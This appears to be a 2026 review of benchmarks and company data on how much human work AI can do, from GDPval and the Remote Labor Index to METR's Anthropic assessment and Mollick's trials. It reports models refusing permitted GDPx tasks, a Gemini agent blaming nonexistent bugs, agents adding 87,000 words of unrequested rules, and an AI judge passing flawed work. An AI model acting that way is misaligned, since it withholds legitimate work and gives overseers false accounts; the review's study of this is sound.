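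Mertens and colleagues think task structure may matter more. In their model, an answer fails if the system makes one fatal error in a chain of dependent steps. The number of steps grows with task length as *T*^γ, and the slope of the curve is −γ/σ, where σ is the spread of everything else that affects success. Debugging a large program would have a high γ, while a long planning document might have a low one because one weak paragraph need not ruin the rest.

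The same formula suggests that careless grading could flatten the curve, because random verdicts add to σ. But near the middle of the curve, about three-quarters of the ratings would have to be coin tosses to reduce a slope of −1.08 to −0.27.

The form of the answers may have had a bigger effect. Raters estimated that the computer and mathematical tasks would take a person 20 hours on average, yet the models had to answer in 700 words or fewer. Much of a person's 20 hours might go into gathering data, trying things out and fixing mistakes. If raters accepted a sensible written answer without any of this work, long tasks would look easier for AI than they are. Mertens and colleagues say the limit mattered little, because 84% of the answers were under 600 words. But the answers would also be short if the examples did not ask for the full work.

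### What the 60% leaves out

Success varied from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair. The study included only the parts of these manual repair jobs that a written answer could cover. This screening removed the tasks least suited to language models, which partly explains why AI's profile looks fairly smooth, with a 19-point range between fields.

That screening affects any estimate of the fraction of tasks AI can do based on this result. About 63% of O*NET tasks passed it. If AI can do 60% of those and none of the others, it can do about 38% of all tasks, counting each one equally. This estimate also assumes that the rated tasks are typical of the 11,768 that passed.

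The raters judged whether a text would be acceptable, but nobody acted on it. A maintenance plan could earn a 7 even if following it would damage a machine. This is a serious concern because many of the consultants with GPT-4 in the consulting experiment submitted a wrong answer to the business case. A rater who spends a few minutes on each answer is less likely to notice such an error than someone who has to work with the result.

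Mertens and colleagues project that, if the trend continues, AI will reach success rates of 88% to 97% on most of the tasks they studied by 2030. The range is 85% to 96% for answers as good as an average worker's and 78% to 91% for better answers. The projected curves flatten as they approach 100%, so AI does not pass from below human level to above it in any particular year. It might reach near-perfect success rates at the level of an average worker by 2035.

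Mertens and colleagues think these dates are more likely to be too early than too late, because growth in computing power may slow. However, the newest models in their survey date from August 2025, so it can't show whether the trend held in 2026. The Remote Labor Index, a test of complete freelance projects, gives some reason to think progress sped up.

### GDPval: files compared with a professional's

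OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks, 30 for each of 44 occupations. The tasks require finished files, such as spreadsheets, slide decks and videos. The occupations are mostly digital, and workers in them earn a total of about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. A task takes an expert seven hours on average and can include up to 38 reference files.

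An expert in the same occupation compares the AI's work with another professional's version without being told which is which. The AI passes if the expert prefers its work or calls a tie. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. Experts could sometimes guess the source from the style, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name, so the comparisons are not perfectly blind.

Scores rose quickly. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans* reports that GPT-4o won or tied 13.7% of comparisons. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original study, reached 47.6%. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026. AI Prompt Packs, a less authoritative source, gives 83% for the later GPT-5.4.

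The 74% consists of 60% wins and 14% ties. If two equally good professionals tied 14% of the time, each would win 43% of comparisons and win or tie 57%. By that standard, GPT-5.2 Pro was better than the professionals, and AI reached parity on these tasks between September 2025 and February 2026. The model's work was still rated worse in 26% of comparisons, which matters to an employer who needs every piece of work to match a professional's.

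Some early failures had little to do with professional knowledge. More than half of the PDF files GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. Prompting the model to check its files as images eliminated the squares and raised its success rate by five percentage points. As with ARC-AGI-3, a better setup partly fixed a weakness without any change to the model.

Newer models do not always do better. On GDPval-AA v2, an adapted version of GDPval run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below GPT-5.6 Sol, which means a judge would prefer Astra's work about 44% of the time. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol, so it may have done less work on each. Despite its large gains in mathematics, Astra was slightly worse than Sol at office work, at least with these settings.

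GDPval's tasks are also more self-contained than most work. The instructions contain everything the AI needs to know, and it gets one attempt and cannot ask questions or respond to feedback. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that depend on talking to other people, proprietary software or extensive unwritten knowledge, and found that models did worse when given less context. Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores would not mean AI had automated these occupations. People would spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking.

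Disorganized files seem to lower scores considerably. Brand and Burnham also review APEX-Agents, a test from the company Mercor with tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. An AI has to find what it needs among files that include duplicates and material from unrelated projects. These tasks take people about two hours, compared with seven for GDPval's, but the best score in February 2026 was only 30%. The comparison with GDPval is not entirely fair, because the task writers used language models to make the APEX-Agents tasks harder.

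### The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept it?

The Remote Labor Index resembles the work of a drop-in remote worker, since it consists of whole projects that freelancers have already completed. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 of them, mostly by paying freelancers on Upwork for samples of past work. The projects include architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis. They took people a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5 hours, and cost a mean of $633 and a median of $200.

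For each project, three evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's. The AI's work passes if a majority judge that a reasonable client would accept it and that it satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best system had an automation rate of 2.5%. In July 2026, Import AI (2026) reported that the best rate had risen to 16.1%. This result, for Claude Fable 5, covered only 218 of the 240 projects because the US government had restricted access to the model before the evaluators could finish, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22 projects, its rate would have been 14.6%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now lists Fable 5 at 15.8%,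 compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. These results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

Part of the increase came from better testing conditions. Brand and Burnham note that the first systems had one hour per project and little relevant software. The newer models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it improved. But better conditions can't explain the whole increase, because Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after the developers had extended the time limit and added software.

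The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% is also much faster than the trend in the MIT survey. On the scale of the logistic formula, the score rose by 2.0 in eight or nine months, while the survey's trend is 0.36 a year. Even if changes in the setup caused half of the increase, progress would still have been three or four times as fast as in the survey.

The Index's results match the survey's on task length. The Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as projects got longer, so time horizons described the results poorly. Models could take minutes to finish some digital art or programming that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled professional can do quickly. People examined complete files for the Index, so short answers and hasty raters cannot explain the flat trend. However, Fable 5 passed only about 35 projects and GPT-5.5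 only 15, so a moderate effect of length could easily have gone unnoticed.

Most of the failures were basic. Across the systems in the original study, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports poor quality in 45.6% of failed projects, incomplete work in 35.7% and unusable or wrongly formatted files in 17.6%. Some projects had more than one of these problems. The successes were concentrated in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval.

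The choice of projects could distort the overall rate in either direction. Evaluators must be able to inspect the result in a web browser, so the Index contains a lot of visual work and leaves out back-end programming, where AI is strong. It also excludes projects that require client contact, such as tutoring, which may be harder for AI to do alone.

Results also depend on who grades the work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted its strictness until it agreed with human evaluators about older AI models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human evaluators did. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was malformed. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right program to catch this, and current AI systems are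 poor at that kind of work.

### GDPx: tasks chosen to be difficult

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, released GDPx on 1 November 2026. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue against choosing a test's occupations by their share of the economy, as GDPval does. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come mainly from sectors that get a high return from the strongest models. GDPx therefore has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology, law, quantitative trading and AI research, and leaves out government, insurance and real estate. Fourteen specialised companies helped write the tasks.

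The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%. By 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 16.4%, according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026).

These scores are low partly by design. SemiAnalysis wanted tasks that left plenty of room for improvement, so a score of 12% does not mean AI can do 12% of the work in these fields. The marking is also strict. Legal and financial tasks normally get no partial credit, and almost every model scored zero on them at launch. In cybersecurity, biology and alignment, a model sometimes loses points because its safety filters stop it from attempting a task. An employer would be right to count a refusal as a failure, but a refusal is weak evidence of what the model can do.

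Even among these difficult tasks, the models have different strengths. At launch, Opus 5.5 led in trading, hardware and chip design; GPT-6 Astra led in AI research and materials science; and Gemini 4 Carbon led in biology and, narrowly, in software engineering.

### How far AI is from "worker-level"

The table shows the best result on each test as of the date given. The MIT survey figure is for leading models on 90-minute tasks.

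| Test | What people or software grade | Pass mark | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT survey | A text of up to 700 words | A manager would use it without edits | Just over 70% (third quarter of 2025) |
| GDPval | Files that take an expert 7 hours | At least as good as a professional's | 74% (February 2026), and 83% for the later GPT-5.4 |
| APEX-Agents | An answer that takes 2 hours to prepare | A list of required facts | 30% (February 2026) |
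| Remote Labor Index | A project that takes 29 hours | A client would accept it, and it is at least as good as a freelancer's | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| GDPx | A difficult specialist task | Varies by field, sometimes all or nothing | 19.3% (November 2026) |

Based on GDPval alone, one could say that AI reached the level of professionals by February 2026, but the best model scored 4% on the Remote Labor Index that same month. The disagreement is even clearer in law, where raters in the MIT survey accepted about half of the answers from models that are now more than a year old, while much newer models got almost nothing right on the legal tasks in GDPx.

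One reason for the gap between GDPval and the Index is that people grade single tasks in GDPval and whole projects in the Index. If a client needs all five parts of a project, and each has an independent 70% chance of being acceptable, the project has a 17% chance of succeeding (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). A system could therefore pass most single tasks and fail most projects without being any worse at the individual parts. The Index also has far more visual work than GDPval, so size is unlikely to be the only reason.

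Changing the pass mark can matter just as much, even when the work stays the same. In the MIT survey, roughly 90% of answers were usable, though some needed editing (a score of at least 4), while 60% needed no edits, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. At the survey's rate of progress, raising the standard from "usable" to "as good as an average worker" delays any given success rate by about a year. Raising it to "better than an average worker" delays it by three or four years.

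Partial credit makes AI look even closer to doing human jobs. Epoch AI tested models on tasks that its own staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65% of the requirements on average. A manager who accepted only complete work could still reject everything a model with that score produced, because each piece of work might meet only about two-thirds of its requirements.

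None of these scores measures the fraction of tasks AI can do across the whole economy. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* counts 29 tests that cover 924 of the 18,797 tasks in O*NET, or about 5%. The MIT survey covers far more tasks but counts each one equally, however many hours people spend on it. Weighting projects by price could also change the result of the Remote Labor Index. The mean project price is three times the median, so a few expensive projects account for much of the $144,000 that clients paid in total. A model that completed 15.8% of the projects might have earned a much larger or smaller share of that money.

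## Observations of AI at work inside organisations

Researchers chose the tasks in the tests described so far. Companies that use AI every day have records of what their staff asked it to do, how often someone had to step in, and whether the work overall went faster. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released some of this information in autumn 2026. Most of it concerns one occupation, AI research, and it comes from companies that sell the systems.

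### The tasks OpenAI's researchers hand over

Researchers at OpenAI give much of their work to coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision. OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) explains how the company studies the agents' sessions. An AI classifier looks for evidence of whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain and groups the rest by the estimated time a person would have needed. It does not time people doing the same work, whereas METR does so for most of its benchmark tasks.

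OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", followed on 18 November and used an updated method. The first two rows of the table give the post's estimated success rates for coding agents without human intervention, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
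| Tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The last two rows are rough calculations that treat the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the geometric midpoint of each band, and fit METR's logistic curve to the two points. By this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months and grew 2.6-fold. If it had doubled every 3.6 months, as on METR's benchmark, it would have grown almost fourfold. The 80% horizon barely changed, but it is far below the length of the shortest tasks in the data, so the estimate could easily be wrong.

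Task length matters much more for OpenAI's agents than in the MIT survey of 6,648 tasks. In October, doubling the length of a task cut the agents' log-odds of success by about 0.46, close to the 0.56 for GPT-5 on METR's tasks. The survey's figure works out at 0.08. OpenAI's agents had to do the whole task, while the survey's models wrote short answers about it, so the gap supports the suspicion that short answers hid much of the difficulty of long tasks.

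Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded alone at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving (running a finished model for users). That is a gap of 2.4 in log-odds. Success on the tasks in the table rose by 1.0 to 1.3 in log-odds over seven months, and at that pace inference and serving work would take another 13 to 16 months to reach 79%. Uneven capability can therefore spread the automation of tasks within a single occupation over more than a year.

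These rates could change without any change in the agents. If researchers split their requests equally between monitoring and serving code, the overall success rate would be 52%. If they then learned to send agents four monitoring tasks for every serving task, it would rise to 68%. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they assign, so the figures do not isolate improvements in capability.

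The success rate can also be biased downwards if researchers give the agent longer and harder tasks as it improves. OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work* describes users of Codex, its coding agent, doing this. By May 2026, more than 70% of them had asked for something that would take a person over an hour. Sorting tasks by length removes part of this effect, but a four-hour task in October may still be harder than a four-hour task in March.

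Company records also show how much help the agents needed, which a test of an agent working alone cannot measure. According to the September post, more than half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. If that held in March, when agents completed 13% of such tasks alone, then agents completed more than 26% with or without help. An employer deciding whether to use agents would care about the combined rate. The 13% rate matters more for judging whether an agent could serve as a drop-in remote worker, although human employees ask for help too.

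People also still made most of the decisions. OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's classification of AI research work, which runs from deciding what to work on, through designing, building, running and analysing, to communicating the results. The agents' output grew in every category between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small fraction of the total. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks.

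Despite these limits, the researchers value the agents highly. In a survey about a hypothetical trade-off, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep them. Under Todd's test, AI research is automated when losing the AI would slow progress more than losing all the human researchers. The 40% figure is well short of that, but it is surprisingly high for agents that fail to complete most half-day tasks alone.

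### How far real work lags behind benchmarks

Naam compared 80% horizons for the same models as estimated from benchmarks and in real work, and calculated gaps of 33-fold at OpenAI and 41-fold at Google. The internal figures come from OpenAI's November post and Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark-based forecasts implied.

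The benchmark side of the comparison is also an estimate. It converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, into the time horizon that METR's method would be expected to give. The estimate for the strongest model available on 1 September is 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes in the table above.

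The choice between 33 and 133 therefore depends mainly on which model is used. A ratio for the strongest model combines the gap between benchmarks and real work with one company's lead over another. Naam reports a similar objection, that Anthropic may simply be far ahead. The model-matched ratios of 33 and 41 avoid most of this problem and are the better guide.

Another objection is that the ECI may be the wrong measure. The conversion does extend beyond the range where METR trusted its earlier measurements, and Kinniment and colleagues say in the title of their November update that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Only an enormous error in the conversion would remove a 33-fold gap, but a smaller one could change its size considerably.

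The third objection is that real work can include impossible tasks, which benchmark designers remove. A real request may rest on a mistaken idea or need access that the agent does not have. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to succeed on 80% overall. Leaving out the impossible tasks would roughly double the 80% horizon in the table, from 16 minutes to about 34.

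Familiarity with the work could explain more of the gap. METR times newcomers, who in its example take four times as long as an experienced employee. If OpenAI's estimates refer to experienced employees, part of the gap comes from using different human baselines. Together, factors of two and four would reduce the gap from a factor of 33 to about 4. Both factors are illustrative, and the remaining gap would still fit METR's finding that agents do worse on messy tasks.

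The factor of 33 is about five doublings, which amounts to a delay of 18 months at METR's benchmark pace. If the internal 80% horizon grew as slowly as the table suggests, doubling in about 19 months, it would take about eight years to reach today's benchmark level. Researchers inside the same company could therefore disagree by more than six years about when agents will reliably do a day's work, depending on which trend they extend. Monthly figures at several success rates would narrow this range more than another benchmark would.

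Naam concludes that forecasters should switch from benchmarks to data from real use. The internal data deserve more weight in predictions about jobs, but they are weaker evidence of what a model can do, because they also depend on the instructions people write, the software around the model and when a researcher loses patience and steps in.

### The pace of research at Anthropic

Observers can also study a research organisation as a whole by asking whether its models improve faster than they used to. METR did this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

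METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation.

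METR guesses, with what it calls substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the original, so AI made progress about 1.67 times as fast. AI could have this effect without being close to a complete AI researcher. If the steps of a project happen in sequence and agents reduce the time for some of them to almost nothing, removing 40% of the total time gives a speed-up of 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.67, while people still do the steps that fill the other 60%.

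The interviews are consistent with this picture. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Uneven systems can therefore have a large effect on AI research before they can do a researcher's whole job. This supports Toner's preference for milestones defined by effects. It is also the exception Narayanan and Kapoor allowed, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors.

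It can still be unclear when a milestone of this kind was reached. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic meets it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) read METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

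The central estimate is 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so nobody could date the crossing of 2 precisely. But estimates of that date would differ by months, far less than the dates implied by different definitions of AGI.

Outsiders cannot check most of the case for the doubling. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions and list the important evidence it could not discuss, but it adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the redactions include the analysis of possible bottlenecks.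 This is a serious gap because one of METR's most consequential findings is that no bottleneck would prevent further acceleration.

The acceleration is visible when unreleased models are included, but the public evidence alone is weaker. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, which would make the recent rise look too steep. Mowshowitz adds that someone who looked only at released models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged pace.

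Anthropic's commercial incentives were mixed. It was preparing to sell shares, and rapid progress appeals to investors, but METR found that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

OpenAI's data have also been used to argue against METR's conclusion. Grendel1209 (2026), in the LessWrong thread *Grendel1209's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's researchers use about ten times as many tokens (units of text that a model processes) as they did in July, while the number of experiments per researcher has almost levelled off. Grendel1209 argues that if AI had doubled the pace at Anthropic, a similar speed-up should be visible at OpenAI, whose models are nearly as good.

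The objection has some force, but the number of experiments is a poor measure of progress. OpenAI says that computing power also limits how many its staff can run, and better-chosen experiments could speed up research even if staff ran no more of them. OpenAI also tightened the security of its research systems in July and August, which disrupted training work. The stronger reason for caution is that METR measured progress on benchmarks. If Naam is right that real work lags further and further behind benchmarks, Anthropic's models could improve twice as fast on well-specified tasks but speed up much less on the rest.

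### Mollick's trials of Claude Fable 5.2

Company statistics show little about what kind of help people had to give. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes this help in detail for one user, who had early access to Claude Fable 5.2. He tested it against a definition of AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done with a computer, and concluded that it "almost" met the definition. He found that the remaining gaps were no longer simple errors or hallucinations, which made them harder to describe.

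In one trial with a clear measure of success, Mollick asked the model to turn a small USB keyboard into a game console. He could find no public instructions for doing this. The model read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard and wrote six working games on its first attempt.

The gaps appeared when success depended on taste. Mollick asked for an engaging version of a demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model covered all 35 major works on the syllabus, and Mollick found no major errors when he checked the result, partly with other AI systems. But the first version was a joyless series of web pages with tests, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. When Mollick asked why a poem's rhythm or word choice mattered, the model produced confident readings that ignored what Auden had said about the poems. The AI made each correction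 in minutes, but only after Mollick pointed out the problem.

The bottleneck task here is recognising that the work is not good enough. This takes a person little time, so a task fraction weighted by hours would give it almost no weight, but without it the website would have been dull. Mollick admits that he cannot always tell whether the AI lacked taste or he had failed to say what he wanted. A new human employee given the same instructions might also have needed a second and third attempt.

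A different lapse of judgement appeared in a multi-day project. 新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), an article from a Chinese AI news outlet, recounts how Mollick had Fable 5.2 direct teams of agents that built 328 three-dimensional worlds in two days. The quality varied and the teams kept repeating one another's themes, so he told them to stop starting new worlds and polish the old ones. Agents he later sent to investigate found that the system had set up a bureaucracy for the polishing, with 87,000 words of rules.

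The same article describes an Anthropic engineer's project in which more than 1,000 agents under Fable 5.2 worked for eight days and produced a prototype operating system that starts on a laptop. Fable 5.2 could evidently direct a large team when the goal was definite. "Polish" is a goal with no natural end, and nobody had told the agents given that goal how much organisation the job was worth. A benchmark that stops after one finished product would miss this kind of failure.

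These trials are anecdotes. Mollick chose the tasks and judged the results himself, knowing that AI had produced them, and no human expert did the same work for comparison. The trials can help find weaknesses that a test could then measure, but they cannot show how common those weaknesses are.

Running a business would be a harder test, because customers decide whether the work is good enough. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to launch one that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and need no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sales representatives about park and water projects before the projects went out to bid. It read public agendas from 201 local governments to prepare the first issues, and estimated its chance of success at 20% to 40%. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team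 of MBA students had produced the plan.

Mollick stopped the trial before launch because he worried that the business would take customers' money without giving them something of quality. The trial produced a plan and a demonstration but no sales, so it did not test whether the AI could handle customers. Mollick suspects that he could make a real attempt at the business with a few hours of human work a week. Three hours a week would be 39 times the 20 minutes a month he had asked for.

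## Why ability is uneven, and whether the unevenness is shrinking

When Mollick asked Claude Fable 5.2 for a game console, success was easy to recognise because the games either ran or didn't. The model also produced a dull literature course, but it had no comparable test for dullness. Developers face the same difference during training, which may explain much of AI's jaggedness.

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. Software can easily score huge numbers of proofs and programs. Toner credits this method with the rapid progress in mathematics and coding, and contrasts those subjects with business strategy, where years may pass before anyone knows what worked. Her more everyday example is planning a summer for several children, which involves comparing camps of different lengths, reading reviews and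 keeping track of which camps their friends are attending. This planning is hard to score automatically, even though it isn't intellectually difficult.

This explanation fits the contrast between AI's proofs of open problems and its useless designs for METR's evaluations, but it fits the visual failures in Humanity's First Exam less well. A program can easily check whether a model has named the right colour for a letter on a neon sign, yet leading models have got such questions wrong. Automatic checking makes an ability easier to train, but a developer still has to choose to train it.

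Anthropic's models show the effect of such choices. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models have mostly done better on software tests and worse on mathematics tests than their overall results would predict. Anthropic's focus on coding agents is a more likely cause than ease of checking, since software can check answers in both subjects. A weakness that comes from a company's priorities can disappear when those priorities change. The mathematics gap may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 came within one point of their overall scores on mathematics tests.

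Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, model this idea mathematically. They calculate what share of the change to a network's parameters in each training step affects each ability. The shares add up to 1, so on a fixed training budget more effort on one ability leaves less for the others, unless the abilities overlap enough for progress in one to help another. Shu and Wei predict that a larger model trained on the same narrow objective will improve broadly but stay uneven. They offer no experiments to test this. In practice, AI companies' budgets have grown quickly, so every ability can improve at once.

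### Abilities that leave few traces in the data

Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, attribute AI's uneven ability to gaps in its training data. Models learn mainly from text, images and other records of what people did, which seldom include the thinking behind it, such as noticing that a plan is failing. Mineault and colleagues call the missing functions "cognitive dark matter". Their list includes metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), cognitive flexibility, lifelong learning, finding new explanations, social and common-sense reasoning, and emotional intelligence.

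To illustrate metacognition, researchers asked three leading models of late 2025, ten times each, to build a web page for practising chess positions in which one move gives checkmate. The models could write competent code for a board with draggable pieces, but they often filled it with illegal positions. In one, it was White's turn although Black was already in check. The program had loaded a chess library that could have caught the mistake. When the researchers gave Claude Code repeated feedback, it kept trying the approach that had failed.

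Toner describes a similar lapse by a Gemini model that was running an online shop. The model wrote a blog post complaining of technical bugs, including a publish button that didn't respond. Only one of the bugs was real. Gemini had been clicking in the wrong places and misidentified the results as bugs.

Mineault and colleagues also look for signs of self-correction in METR's data. Suppose an AI has the same chance of making a fatal error in every minute of work. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and the ratio of its 80% horizon to its 50% horizon is

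log 0.8 / log 0.5 ≈ 0.32.

The length of task a worker completes 80% of the time, divided by the length it completes 50% of the time (its 50% horizon), is 0.32 if the worker makes errors at a constant rate. A smaller ratio means that success falls more slowly as tasks get longer, as it would if the worker caught some errors along the way. The ratio was close to 0.32 for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, has stayed near 0.2 for models since GPT-4, and is 0.04 for people. When a task is ten times as long as one the worker completes 80% of the time, the fitted curves give success rates of 11% for a constant error rate, 34% for recent models and 60% for people. Between GPT-4 and Claude Mythos, the 50% horizon grew 240-fold, from 4 minutes to 16 hours, but the ratio hardly changed. Mineault and colleagues conclude that models now make fewer errors per step but are no better at recovering from them.

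The comparison with people is shaky. It uses a curve through two approximate points, a 50% success rate on 90-minute tasks and 20% on 16-hour tasks. Taken literally, the curve gives people an 80% horizon of less than four minutes, compared with 25 minutes for GPT-5. The shape of the curve could also come from differences between people. If the weaker testers fail on short tasks and the best ones succeed on long tasks, the group's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, even if nobody corrects an error.

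Some later results also count against the broader theory. The classification that Mineault and colleagues use counts visual perception as mastered by AI, and images are plentiful in training data, yet visual perception caused most of the errors in Humanity's First Exam. In August 2026, Mineault and colleagues cited the ARC-AGI tests as evidence that models struggle when the rules are unknown. A month later, GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its earlier reasoning, and ARC Prize observed it reducing unfamiliar games to logical rules in its own shorthand. Mineault and colleagues propose to teach such abilities with eye-tracking, spoken commentary and brain recordings of people at work, but the large datasets this would need do not exist yet, and at least one of the abilities on their list has improved without them.

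### A network small enough to inspect

In a commercial model, nobody knows exactly which intermediate results a correct answer requires. Tsiokos (2026) avoided this problem in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* by inventing a task with two known layers and training small neural networks on it.

A network sees a series of boards, each with four records, and each record puts a weight into one of five slots. The lower layer of the task is to add up the weights in every slot. The upper layer is to predict whether the next board's total in slot 1 will be low, middling or high, which depends on a hidden switch. A high total in slot 1 turns the switch on, a low total turns it off, and a middling total leaves it unchanged. The probabilities of a low, middling or high total on the next board are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 when the switch is off, and 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 when it is on. To predict the next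 total, a network has to read slot 1 and remember earlier boards, but it can ignore the other four slots.

Tsiokos trained networks on the prediction alone, then tested what they had learned about the sums with a probe, a simple classifier for reading a quantity from a network's internal state. The probe's accuracy for slot 1 rose from 26–37% before training to 97–98% afterwards, while its accuracy for the other slots fell from 24–37% to 5–10%. In a different version of the task, where predictions could depend on any of the five slots, all five became readable. Training on the upper layer had taught the networks the parts of the lower layer that the predictions needed much better than the rest.

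The networks predicted well on average but failed seriously on some histories. Their mean prediction error was at most 0.0003 bits, compared with 0.0135 for a predictor given the current board but no history. On histories constructed for the test, the worst predictions were wrong by about 0.25 in total probability. That equals the distance between the two sets of probabilities, so the network was about as wrong as if it had the switch in the wrong position.

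In a later set of three networks, most misread boards had slot 1 totals close to the cut-offs between low, middling and high (57 of 58, 289 of 328 and 87 of 87). Extra training on boards near the cut-offs didn't reliably fix this. Tsiokos's networks sometimes had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it in their predictions, whereas in Gans's bridge model unreliability comes from gaps in what a system knows. Some networks learned to output the sums through a separate channel, and connecting that channel to the prediction reduced misreadings by a factor of 1.3 to 17. The format of the information also mattered. Networks misread at most 2 of 24,435 boards when they received exact totals with a separate input for each possible value, but between 10 and 317 when they received the same totals as fractions.

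Further training could also destroy an ability. Tsiokos began with three networks that correctly added up all 1,555 possible sequences for a single slot. After one training step on the prediction alone, they got only 393, 5 and 518 of them right. Steps a tenth of the size did far less damage, and blocking the prediction's influence on the adding network prevented the damage completely. If large models behave similarly, a developer who fixes one weakness may create another.

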